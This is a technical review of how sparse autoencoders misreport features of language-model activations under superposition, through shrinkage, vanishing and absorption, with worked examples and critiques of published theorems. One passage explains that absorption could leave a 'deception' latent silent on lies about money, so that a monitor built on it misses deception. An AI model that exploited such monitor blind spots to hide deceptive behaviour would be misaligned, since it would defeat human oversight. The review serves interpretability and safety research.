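# Feature shrinkage and absorption in sparse autoencoders under superposition

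## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and three ways a feature can be misreported

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for each token (a word or a piece of a word). A single number in that list rarely corresponds to a property a person could name. The SAE rewrites the list as a sum of contributions from a few units. Researchers hope that each unit corresponds to one recognisable property of the input, such as the text being in French or a word beginning with the letter S. They can then use the units as labels for what the larger network represents.

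The labels can be wrong in three ways. In feature shrinkage, a unit activates too weakly for the strength of the property it represents. In vanishing, it stays at zero even though the property is present. In feature absorption, a unit for a general property stays at zero on certain inputs with that property because a unit for a narrower property covers them. These errors are hard to notice because an SAE can make any of them and still reconstruct its input accurately.

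### Features as directions

Most SAE work relies on the account of how networks store features in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which treats a feature as a property of the input that has its own direction in activation space. The stronger the property, the further the activation moves along that direction, and the contributions of several properties add up. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" lands near the vector for "queen". A property can be a complicated function of the text, but the activation is a linear function of the properties' strengths. The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and lean towards one in which a feature is any property of the input that a large enough network would reliably represent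 with its own neuron, which they admit is slightly circular.

A space holds only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. A network that represents more features than that must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This can work because most features are absent from most inputs, so two overlapping features seldom occur together. The number of almost perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the dimension, so many features can fit with little overlap.

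Three directions in a plane are enough to show how features in superposition interfere with each other. Three arrows of length 1, drawn from one point at 120 degrees to each other, can represent French text, program code and legal language. The inner product of the activation with a feature's arrow measures how strongly that feature is present. Each arrow has inner product 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the others, so a page of a French novel gives 1 for French and a spurious −1/2 for code and for law. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, removes the spurious values and makes the reading exactly right.

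It stops being right when features occur together, because each one then takes half its own strength off the readings of the others.

| Input | True strengths (French, code, law) | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A French novel | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A French comment in a program | 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at full strength | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The bottom row is the worst case because the three arrows cancel. The activation is then the same zero vector that an empty input gives, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

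Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements on its own. Their network compresses a list of feature strengths into a narrower layer and reconstructs it with a ReLU at the output. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, it gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Storing features in opposite directions adds little error because the ReLU removes negative interference whenever a feature occurs alone. The researchers write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

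Superposition was meant to explain polysemantic neurons. A neuron here is one coordinate of an activation, and it is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features and monosemantic if it responds to one. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two perpendicular features are rotated 45 degrees away from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, but the features still don't overlap, and rotating them back undoes the mixture. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) name regularisation and noise during training as further causes of polysemanticity. The SAE errors in the table above depend on the angles between feature directions, which rotation doesn't change, and not on how polysemantic the neurons are.

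### The notation

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) formalize the same picture in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They consider n ground-truth features, the quantities that the theory takes the network to represent, with non-negative strengths x = (x_1, …, x_n). Each strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity level, independently of the others, so at S = 0.99 a feature is absent from 99% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues also assume that a feature's strength, when present, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, but Cui and colleagues drop this assumption.

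The layer has n_p dimensions, with n larger than n_p, and its activation is

x_p = W_p x.

Column i of the matrix W_p is the direction of feature i. The subscript p stands for "polysemantic". All the angles sit in the overlap matrix

G = W_p^T W_p,

whose entry G_ij is the inner product of directions i and j. The diagonal holds squared lengths, which are 1 for arrows of length 1, and the off-diagonal entries are the interference. For the three arrows in the plane, G has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. Measuring every feature along its own direction amounts to computing W_p^T x_p, which equals Gx, and a ReLU applied to Gx gives the right-hand column of the table.

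Definitions of superposition differ slightly. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, contrast it with a diagonal G, so any two directions that are not perpendicular count. Elhage and colleagues require that G have no inverse. Two directions at 80 degrees in a plane meet only the first condition. When n exceeds n_p and every feature has its own direction, both conditions hold.

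### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has one hidden layer, wider than the activation it works on. Its encoder computes

z = σ(W_enc x_p + b_enc)

and its decoder rebuilds the activation as

x̂_p = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z is a latent. A latent's encoder direction (a row of W_enc) determines which inputs activate it. When active, the latent adds its decoder direction (a column of W_dec) to the reconstructed activation. The b terms are constant offsets, and σ is the activation function. Training lowers the reconstruction loss, the average of ‖x_p − x̂_p‖² over inputs.

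Some SAEs have tied weights, meaning the decoder is the encoder's transpose, so each latent reads and writes along the same direction. Cui and colleagues analyse this version without offsets, using a single matrix W_m to encode the input as z = σ(W_m x_p) and decode it as x̂_p = W_m^T z.

A sparse code has few active latents. This sparsity has to come from the activation rule or from an extra term in the loss, because the reconstruction loss alone does not encourage it. Two common measures of sparsity are L0, the number of active latents, and L1, the sum of their activations.

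ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a latent is active wherever its pre-activation (the value before the activation rule applies) is positive. ReLU SAEs usually come with an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the L1 sum to the training loss and so penalizes large activations as well as numerous ones. TopK keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 directly. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each latent a learned threshold. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. ReLU can imitate this threshold only with a negative offset, which also lowers the values that survive. With a threshold of 0.3, a pre-activation of 1 becomes 0.7 under ReLU but stays at 1 under JumpReLU.

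A user of an SAE wants z to match x. The recovery loss measures this as the average of ‖x − z‖² after matching each latent to the right feature. (The order of latents is arbitrary, and surplus latents should be zero.) Training cannot use the recovery loss because it has access to x_p but not to x. The reconstruction and recovery losses can differ greatly. In the bottom row of the table, all three features are active but x_p is zero, so an SAE without offsets returns zero. The squared reconstruction error is then 0, while the squared recovery error is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. All three features are rarely active at once when S is close to 1, but the reconstruction error does not show when this happens.

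### Shrinkage, vanishing and absorption

Shrinkage means that a latent's activation is lower than the true strength of its feature. Suppose an SAE reads along the three arrows in the plane. On the French comment in a program, its latent for French activates at 0.8 instead of the true strength of 1 because the directions overlap. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) defines shrinkage as a "systematic underestimation of feature activations" and attributes it instead to the L1 penalty, which would act even on perpendicular features. Shrinkage is also commonly called feature suppression, as in the Alignment Forum post *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*.

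Vanishing is shrinkage to zero. The same French comment contains code at strength 0.4, but the code latent is zero because the interference from French (−0.5) outweighs the code signal.

Absorption has a different cause. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and illustrates it with the property "starts with S" and the word "short". "Starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child, since the child occurs only when the parent does. A faithful SAE would activate a latent for each feature on "short". But an SAE can produce the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent, and so a sparser code, if the "short" latent adds both feature directions and the "starts with S" latent stays at zero on that word. The parent latent still fires on "sun" and "seven", so it looks like a detector for the letter S, but its encoder detects "starts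 with S, except the word *short*". The child latent's decoder direction now combines the two features, which is called merging. Absorption doesn't require the two feature directions to overlap and occurs just as well when they are perpendicular.

Whether a feature has vanished or been absorbed, the latent that should have fired is zero. Under absorption, another active latent adds the missing feature's direction to the reconstruction, whereas no latent does so for a vanished feature. Shrinkage is similarly hard to tell apart from partial absorption. The post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* describes "partial absorption" as the parent latent firing weakly instead of falling to zero, so that latent's value alone isn't enough to distinguish it from shrinkage.

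### Feature splitting and dead latents

Feature splitting is easy to confuse with absorption, which Chanin and colleagues treat as a bad variant of splitting. In a split, a wider SAE has several narrow latents where a smaller one had a single broad latent. For example, a "starts with L" latent may become one latent for the capital and another for the lower-case letter. Together the two still cover every L-word, and each fires where its label implies. Depending on the purpose, the pair may be more useful than the single latent. Absorption leaves a latent that still looks general but has exceptions that its label doesn't reveal. Shi and colleagues warn that splitting can also improve the training objective without recovering any additional features.

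A dead latent is one that no input activates. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes death under ReLU, where no input lifts the latent's pre-activation above zero, from death under TopK, where a latent also counts as dead if it never ranks among the k largest. In practice, researchers call a latent dead if it stays inactive over a finite run of text, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) sets the threshold at 10 million tokens. Dead latents waste capacity but rarely mislead anyone, because they have no activations to label. A parent latent that fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover is more likely to mislead, because it still activates often on others and people label it.

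### Why a silent latent matters

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most. This checks whether the latent fires for the right reason, but it does not examine the inputs on which the latent did not fire. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a latent that would get a very clean label by this method because it activates only on apostrophes, but notes that it does not activate on all of them.

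This hardly matters for apostrophes, but people naturally read a labelled latent's zero as "the concept is absent". Chanin and colleagues worry about uses that depend on that inference, such as tracking bias or deceptive behaviour. For example, a latent labelled "deception" might stay at zero on lies about money because a latent for financial fraud carries the general deception direction. A monitor built on the "deception" latent would then classify those lies as honest. Shrinkage causes errors when a monitor uses a threshold, because the weakened reading can fall below a threshold that the true strength would have exceeded. Absorption also makes it harder to trace a model's computation from latent to latent, since the parent latent appears to play no part on inputs where the parent feature does.

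### Where the true features are known

Every definition above compares a latent with a ground-truth feature, and in a trained language model nobody has a list of those.

Theorists assume the features exist. They specify x, S and W_p and derive what the best SAE would return, and the answer is exact as long as their assumptions hold. Some of these assumptions are strong. Cui and colleagues omit the offsets and assume that every feature occurs independently, which rules out parent and child features, so the theory of absorption needs different premises from the theory of shrinkage by overlap.

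Experiments on synthetic data also use known features, but they test a trained SAE instead of an idealised optimum. The researcher picks the feature directions, draws the strengths, trains the SAE on the resulting activations and compares z with x to compute the recovery loss. The data can include parent and child features, correlations or unequal frequencies. Shi and colleagues note that such an experiment establishes recovery only for the chosen generator, and that applying the conclusion to a trained network requires checking the distribution of that network's own features, which is unknown.

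The true features of a trained model are unknown, so researchers have to use substitutes. They can always measure reconstruction loss. For a property that someone can name and label, such as a word's first letter, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations) can stand in for the missing feature, but this works only for properties that researchers think to test. Shi and colleagues raise a deeper ambiguity about merged latents. The network may itself have merged two correlated features into one direction. An SAE that copies the mixture then describes the network correctly, even though it does not match the researcher's list of features.

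## Shrinkage and vanishing predicted from overlap alone

Cui and colleagues argue that overlap between feature directions is enough to cause shrinkage without any penalty, although researchers often blame the L1 penalty. To isolate the effect of overlap, they omit the sparsity term, so their tied SAE, which has a single weight matrix W_m and no offsets, minimizes only the reconstruction loss.

The argument rests on three theorems. Theorem 1 states that, at any sparsity level, the reconstruction loss is lowest when W_m = W_p^T. Each ground-truth feature then has its own latent, which reads and writes along exactly that feature's direction. Theorem 2 states that, as S approaches 1, the same weights give z = x if the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features, so the latents match the true strengths. Theorem 3 states that, with exactly as many latents as features, no other weights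 reach the minimum in that limit. All three theorems ignore the order of the latents and any surplus latents with zero weights. If the theorems hold, a well-trained SAE always finds the right directions, but it gives the right strengths only when features are extremely sparse.

An earlier version of the paper, *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), made the claim about W_p^T only for S approaching 1. The general prediction that SAEs shrink features depends on the later extension of this claim to every sparsity level.

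### How overlap lowers a latent

With W_m = W_p^T, the latents are z = ReLU(Gx). For directions of length 1, latent i is

z_i = ReLU(x_i + Σ_{j≠i} G_ij x_j).

The latent receives its own feature at full strength, x_i, plus the strength of every other active feature multiplied by its overlap. Strengths are never negative, so an active feature with a negative overlap always subtracts. If no overlap is positive, as Cui and colleagues assume, other features can only reduce the latent's value. The latent then falls below x_i whenever an overlapping feature is active, and it vanishes when the subtractions total x_i or more.

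Cui and colleagues give two examples, both with three features in two dimensions. In one, feature 1 has a dimension to itself, while features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the other, so G_23 = −1. In the other example, the features form the same triangle of directions as the arrows for French, code and law, so every overlap is −1/2.

| Arrangement | Feature | True strength | Interference | Latent |
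|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| | 2 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| | 3 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Triangle | 1 | 0.7 | −(0.5 + 0.3)/2 = −0.4 | 0.3 |
| | 2 | 0.5 | −(0.7 + 0.3)/2 = −0.5 | 0 |
| | 3 | 0.3 | −(0.7 + 0.5)/2 = −0.6 | 0 |

In the opposite-pair example, feature 2 is the strongest, but its latent drops to 0.2 while the latent for feature 1 stays at 0.5. Describing the input by its most active latent would therefore miss the strongest feature. Feature 3 vanishes despite a strength of 0.8.

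The reconstruction is nevertheless perfect. Features 2 and 3 cancel except for a remainder of 0.2, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the latents rebuild exactly that. The squared reconstruction error is 0, while the squared recovery error is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. A better encoder would not help, because an input with true strengths (0.5, 0.2, 0) produces the same activation. (The earlier version of the paper used the input (1, 1, 0) and gave its latents as (1, 0, 0). This is a slip. Features 1 and 2 are perpendicular, so the SAE recovers that input exactly; it is (1, 1, 1) that gives (1, 0, 0).)

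In the triangle, a better encoder would recover some of what is missing. The three arrows sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged, which makes (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) indistinguishable from (0.4, 0.2, 0). A search for the sparsest non-negative combination would return (0.4, 0.2, 0). The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0) because its encoder computes each inner product separately, without correcting for the overlap between the two remaining features. Its squared reconstruction error is 0.03, a quarter of the activation's squared length of 0.12.

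### How sparse is sparse enough

A feature that occurs alone does not shrink, because nothing interferes with its latent and the ReLU sets the other latents to zero. The decoder then reconstructs the activation exactly. Theorem 2 follows because, as S approaches 1, almost every non-empty input has a single active feature.

Cui and colleagues give the share of non-empty inputs with exactly one active feature as

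n(1 − S)S^(n−1) / (1 − S^n).

The relevant quantity is n(1 − S), the average number of features in an input. With 200 features and S = 0.99, inputs contain two features on average, and only 31% of non-empty inputs contain exactly one. Raising that share to 99% requires an S of about 0.9999, at which point 98% of all inputs contain no features.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the condition explicitly as 1 − S ≤ 1/n, which means at most one active feature on average. They approximate the loss by a sum over features that occur alone and show that the approximation is off by at most n²C(1 − S)², where C is the largest squared reconstruction error on any input. This bound is informative only when 1 − S is well below 1/n. When 1 − S equals 1/n, the bound equals C, which an average loss cannot exceed anyway.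 With 200 features, this happens at S = 0.995, where 58% of non-empty inputs contain exactly one active feature.

Language models are probably nowhere near this regime. The SAE that Cui and colleagues trained on one keeps 32 latents active on every token.

However, features that occur together cause shrinkage only if they overlap, and in the geometry behind Theorem 1 few of them do. Its proof divides the features into groups. Features in different groups are perpendicular, and within a group of p features every pair has an overlap of −1/(p − 1). An opposite pair is a group of two and a triangle is a group of three. (Cui and colleagues call the groups polygons, but four directions with equal overlaps of −1/3 form a tetrahedron, not a square.)

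Extreme sparsity guarantees exact recovery, but when features form opposite pairs, ordinary sparsity is enough to recover almost all inputs exactly. Suppose that 200 features form 100 such pairs. At S = 0.99, only 1% of inputs activate both members of at least one pair, so the SAE recovers 98.9% of the non-empty inputs exactly, even though just 31% of them have a single active feature.

Packing features more densely increases interference. If 200 directions point at random in 20 dimensions, nearly all of them overlap. With S still at 0.99 and the strengths of present features uniform between 0 and 1, the interference on a latent has a standard deviation of about 0.18 before the ReLU, compared with a mean strength of 0.5. But random overlaps are as often positive as negative, so this interference raises latents as often as it lowers them. Overlap causes systematic shrinkage only if the overlaps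 between features that occur together are mostly negative.

### Whether training leads to these weights

The prediction applies to trained SAEs only if training reaches W_p^T, which the proofs do not establish. The objections below are each short enough to repeat by hand. Unless a source is named, they are this report's own calculations, not published criticism.

The proof of Theorem 1 differentiates the loss and then equates a zero gradient with a reconstruction error that averages to zero over inputs. The error does average to zero for W_p^T, but the gradient contains the error multiplied by quantities that vary with the input, such as the latents' activations, and this product can have a non-zero average even when the error does not. Even a zero gradient would not prove that the weights are the best possible. On the triangle, an SAE whose weights are all zero also has an error that averages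 to zero, because its error is the activation itself and the three arrows cancel, but it reconstructs nothing.

W_p^T is not a local minimum on the triangle. The input (1, 1, 0) has an activation of length 1 and latents of (0.5, 0.5, 0), which rebuild it at half its length. Scaling up all the weights slightly reduces this error. It adds almost no error on inputs with one feature, where the error starts at zero and grows only with the square of the change. If every present feature has strength 1 and S = 0.9, increasing the weights by 1.3% lowers the loss from 0.00675 to 0.00657. The improvement is tiny, so W_p^T is a good approximation to the best scaling here, but it isn't a minimum, contrary to Theorem 1. Under the assumption of no positive overlaps, the same thing happens whenever two latents with a negative overlap can be active together. It doesn't happen with opposite pairs, because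 at most one latent of the pair is ever active.

Unlike W_p^T, a wider SAE can reconstruct every input exactly, with tied weights and no offsets. It has two latents for each dimension of the activation, one for the coordinate and one for its negative. At most one of the two is active, and the decoder restores the value with the right sign. This takes 2n_p latents, or four on the triangle. W_p^T with a spare fourth latent still leaves the error of 0.00675.

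The perfect SAE's latents are the original neurons split by sign, so it is useless for interpretation, but the loss does not penalize it. A TopK rule with k below n_p would exclude this SAE because it activates about one latent per dimension. Sparsity in the SAE therefore matters more than the theorems suggest, although the earlier version of the paper describes a sparsity penalty as unnecessary for recovery.

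Theorem 3, on uniqueness, fails for a related reason. Its proof reduces the problem to the equation

W_p = W_m^T ReLU(W_m W_p)

and solves it only for the case in which W_p is the 2-by-2 identity matrix. That is two perpendicular features in two dimensions, with no superposition. Cui and colleagues then assert the result for every W_p.

An SAE can reconstruct every input exactly without its latents matching the true features. Suppose four features are stored as two opposite pairs at right angles in a plane, one of the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues' toy network learned. Four latents along the true directions give zero reconstruction loss, and so do four latents rotated by 45 degrees from them. In the rotated SAE, every latent responds to two features, and a lone feature of strength 1 activates two latents at 0.71 each. With latents along the true directions, the same feature activates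 one latent at 1. A sparsity constraint would favour the true directions because both L0 and L1 are lower.

Tang and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original paper, reach the same conclusion for SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights. When the loss counts only inputs with a single active feature, it is zero if and only if the SAE reconstructs each feature's direction correctly. With more latents than features, this requirement leaves some weights undetermined, and some solutions recover no true feature. In a demonstration with four known directions, their SAE reached a loss near zero even though its encoder directions did not match the true ones.

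*Paper Walkthroughs*, an online summary of that work, describes this outcome as convergence to "a different global minimum". It also reports a larger test with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions at S = 0.99. A ReLU SAE recovered none of the features, while a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, recovered 84.8%. The activation rule evidently strongly affects which solution training finds.

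Training can also get stuck before it reaches any of these solutions. Tang and colleagues describe two perpendicular features that both activate latent 1 while latent 2 is dead. The decoder outputs the average of the two directions every time. A perfect solution exists, but neither adjusting the decoder alone nor slightly adjusting the encoder alone lowers the loss.

### How many directions can avoid positive overlap

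With a ReLU, Theorems 2 and 3 also require every overlap to be zero or negative. At most 2n_p directions can meet this condition in a space of n_p dimensions, so the theorems apply only to mild superposition.

To see why, we can start with a line, which has only two directions. In a space with more dimensions, we can pick one direction and project all the others onto the space perpendicular to it. The projections still have no positive overlaps with each other, and only the exact opposite of the chosen direction projects to zero. Each additional dimension therefore allows at most two more directions.

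In a plane the limit is four directions, so the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues' network learned breaks the assumption. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of +0.31. With W_p^T as the encoder, a lone feature of strength 1 activates its own latent at 1 and both neighbours at 0.31. The decoder then adds all three directions, making the reconstruction 19% too long. Reducing all the weights by about 8% makes the reconstruction of lone features exact, but it leaves the latents at 0.92, 0.28 and 0.28. So even in the limit of extreme sparsity, an SAE can reach zero reconstruction loss with latent activations that don't match the feature strengths.

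Other activation rules help only in part. TopK with k = 1 removes the two spurious activations. Cui and colleagues claim that TopK also works for a range of larger k. On the pentagon, that range would include k = 2, but k = 2 keeps one of the neighbours. A JumpReLU threshold just above 0.31 removes both neighbours, but it also sets to zero any feature present at a strength of 0.3 or less.

Tang and colleagues allow for positive overlaps by bounding the loss at W_p^T instead of claiming it is zero. If there are n features and M is the largest overlap, the loss is at most n²M² times the loss of an SAE that outputs nothing. With 1,000 features, the bound is therefore useful only when no overlap exceeds 0.001.

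Superposition could involve many more than two features per dimension. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove that, for large enough d, a d-dimensional space can hold d³ directions whose overlaps are all smaller than a constant times 1/√d. Some of those overlaps must be positive, because at most 2d directions can avoid positive overlap. Cui and colleagues put 200 features into 20 dimensions in their own synthetic experiments, where the limit is 40.

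These objections do not affect the shrinkage formula, which is only algebra. Any SAE whose weights are W_p^T has latents equal to ReLU(Gx), whether or not those weights are optimal. Nor do they affect Theorem 4, on the error that training cannot remove, because it also takes these weights as given. Whether trained SAEs come close to W_p^T is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the offsets that the theory omits. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen et al., 2026) proves that a training algorithm that adapts the offsets recovers all the features, provided that the data follow the paper's statistical model.

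### Features that occur together

The case for negative overlaps comes from toy models in which features occur independently. In real text, features are correlated. For example, a passage that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies how such correlations affect the overlaps.

They recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in each chunk of a Wikipedia corpus, and trained an autoencoder to compress this list into far fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The words serve as the known features. The network's output for word i is

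ReLU(‖w_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} G_ij x_j + b_i),

where w_i is the word's direction. This is the shrinkage formula with an offset added and with directions that need not have length 1.

When the network had few dimensions, or when training penalized large weights, words that occur together tended to have similar directions. "December" therefore adds to the output for "Christmas" instead of subtracting from it, which Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference. In the simplest case, a linear network with m dimensions and data that vary in at most m dimensions, the interference on feature i equals (1 − ‖w_i‖²)x_i on every input. If ‖w_i‖² is 0.4, the feature's own direction supplies 40% of its strength and the features that accompany it supply the other 60%.

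Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, encourages this arrangement. Storing every feature at full length and filtering out the interference with a ReLU requires squared weights that sum to about the number of features. Constructive interference can work with a sum equal to the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, this sum is a tenth as large.

A feature can shrink when it occurs alone and recover when it occurs with others, which is the reverse of the pattern that Cui and colleagues predict. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band members are too rare for the network to give them nearly independent directions. When one of these words is the only active feature, the network barely reconstructs it, but on real text the network explains more than half of the variance in whether the word is present. In 81% of the test samples that contain "Beatles", the accompanying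 words improved its reconstruction. These words can also raise the output for "Beatles" when it is absent, and the network uses a negative offset and the ReLU to suppress these false positives.

Which arrangement a network learns depends partly on how many dimensions it has. Prieto and colleagues also trained a small ReLU autoencoder on 12 features whose correlations form a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, it arranged the features in a circle, where neighbours overlap positively. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs. The switch came at six because 12 directions can't avoid positive overlap in fewer dimensions.

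Constructive interference and filtering coexisted on the Wikipedia data. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the researchers' standard, whereas 4,073 words needed a non-linear decoder. Interference that a ReLU must filter out therefore affected more words than constructive interference did, although the frequent words account for much of the text.

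These overlaps come from an autoencoder trained on word lists, not from a language model, and Prieto and colleagues did not train an SAE on them. They do cite earlier studies of language models in which related features cluster together, as we would expect if the overlaps were positive. An SAE that learned such directions exactly and had no offsets would make some activations too strong, whereas shrinkage makes them too weak. For example, its "Christmas" latent would activate on passages that mention December and winter but not Christmas, and it would be too strong on many that mention all three.

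## The part of the error that training cannot remove

An SAE can learn every feature direction correctly and still get the feature strengths wrong. Theorem 4 of Cui and colleagues gives exactly how much of that error appears in the reconstruction loss for an SAE with weights W_m = W_p^T.

The derivation is short. Let e = x − z be the true strengths minus the latents. The activation is W_p x and the reconstruction is W_p z, so they differ by W_p e. The squared length of W_p e is e^T G e, while the squared recovery error is simply e^T e. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over inputs gives

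reconstruction loss − recovery loss = E[e^T (G − I) e],

where I is the identity matrix and E denotes the average. (The published statement leaves out the average on the right-hand side.)

For directions of length 1, G − I has zeros on its diagonal and the overlaps everywhere else. Each pair of features therefore contributes twice their overlap times the product of their errors. If two features with a negative overlap both shrink, their contribution is negative and the reconstruction loss is smaller than the recovery loss. The first two rows below are the examples from the previous section, with true strengths (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.5, 0.3).

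| Arrangement | Error e | Squared recovery error | Contribution of overlaps | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 0, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.28 | −1.28 | 0 |
| Triangle | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.50 | −0.47 | 0.03 |
| Two features at 60 degrees, both at strength 1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.50 | +0.25 | 0.75 |

In the last row the overlap is positive, so each latent reads 1.5 instead of 1, and the reconstruction loss overstates the recovery loss.

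Cui and colleagues point out that training cannot change G − I, because the overlaps are a property of the network under study. Training can change e, but not in the theorem's setting, where fixing the weights at W_p^T also fixes the latents. The derivation only requires the decoder to be W_p and holds for any latents, so we can keep the decoder, use a better encoder and ask how far e can fall.

The effect of an error on the reconstruction depends on the error's direction. G has rank at most n_p, so e can grow in at least n − n_p independent directions without changing the reconstruction. The triangle has one such direction, an equal error in all three strengths. The error (0.4, 0.5, 0.3) splits into (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0.1, −0.1). The first part adds 0.48 to the squared recovery error and nothing to the reconstruction error. The second adds 0.02 to the squared recovery error and 0.03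 to the reconstruction error. So 96% of the squared recovery error on this input has no effect on the loss that training minimizes. With 200 features in 20 dimensions, at least 180 independent directions of error leave the reconstruction unchanged.

### Lost information and encoder failure

Cui and colleagues conclude that full disentanglement is "mathematically impossible under realistic sparsity". The triangle example suggests that this claim is too strong, because two separate failures produce its error of 0.50, and only one is unavoidable.

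Training cannot remove the error caused by lost information. The feature values (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) produce the same activation as their sparsest exact code, (0.4, 0.2, 0), so the two cannot be distinguished from the activation alone. If the true values are (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), a method that returns the sparsest code is 0.3 too low on every feature, and its squared recovery error is 0.27.

The sparsest code is usually right, however, if features are sparse. Suppose that the strengths of present features are uniform between 0 and 1. Given this activation, the probability that the third feature is really absent is

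S / (S + 0.6(1 − S)),

where 0.6 is the most that we can add to all three strengths of the sparsest code before the largest exceeds 1. This comes to 62.5% at S = 0.5, 94% at S = 0.9 and 99.4% at S = 0.99. The activation never settles the question, but a bet on the sparsest code wins nearly every time at high sparsity.

The encoder causes the other failure by returning (0.3, 0, 0) instead of the sparsest code, which raises the squared recovery error from 0.27 to 0.50.

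Repeating the encoding step corrects this error. The second pass subtracts the reconstruction from the activation, measures the remainder along the same three directions, adds the results to the latents and sets any negative latents to zero.

| Pass | Latents | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the SAE's output) | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.15, 0 | 0.0075 |
| 3 | 0.375, 0.15, 0 | 0.0019 |
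| 4 | 0.375, 0.1875, 0 | 0.0005 |
| Limit | 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0 |

The second pass recovers the feature that vanished in the first. Running two passes is a simple version of iterative sparse coding, which solves a small optimization problem for every activation instead of applying one fixed formula.

### When sparse features can be recovered

The mathematics of recovering sparse quantities from too few measurements is called compressed sensing. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, apply it to superposition. If at most K features are active at once, their strengths are recoverable with high probability when

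n_p > C · K log(n/K)

for some constant C. The number of features enters only through a logarithm, so a network can add many more features at little cost as long as few of them are active together.

This result assumes that the feature directions have the restricted isometry property, which means that W_p roughly preserves the length of every vector v with few non-zero entries. More precisely, ‖W_p v‖² lies within a small fraction δ of ‖v‖² for every such v. Random directions have this property with high probability if there are enough dimensions.

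The property also bounds the gap in Theorem 4. If x and z each have at most K non-zero entries, then e has at most 2K. When the property holds for vectors that sparse, the reconstruction loss lies within a fraction δ of the recovery loss, so a sparse code with a low reconstruction error must be close to the true strengths. The free directions of error still exist, but moving along any of them changes many features at once, which would make the code dense.

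Cui and colleagues' geometry violates this assumption. Two features in an opposite pair cancel completely when their strengths are equal, as do three features in a triangle. Their result differs from the compressed-sensing result mainly because the two assume different arrangements of features. If a network stores features in tight groups that cancel, no method can recover certain inputs, although few of these occur at high sparsity. If the directions are closer to random, no small set of features cancels, and sparse inputs are recoverable. Nobody has established which description fits a language model. The word-list experiments of Prieto and colleagues suggest a third possibility, in which related features cluster together.

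A cruder condition uses only the largest overlap, and we can derive it in a few lines. Let μ be the size of the largest overlap, ignoring its sign. If two different codes with at most K active features give the same activation, their difference v has at most 2K non-zero entries and satisfies Gv = 0. Take the largest entry of v. The other entries, multiplied by their overlaps, must cancel it, and there are at most 2K − 1 of them, each no larger. This is only possible if (2K − 1)μ is at least 1. So the sparse code is unique whenever

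K < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

With overlaps of at most 0.1, this condition guarantees uniqueness for up to five active features. It is sufficient but not necessary, and the true limit is often higher. On the triangle, where μ = 1/2, the condition covers only one active feature, but two can also be recovered because strengths cannot be negative.

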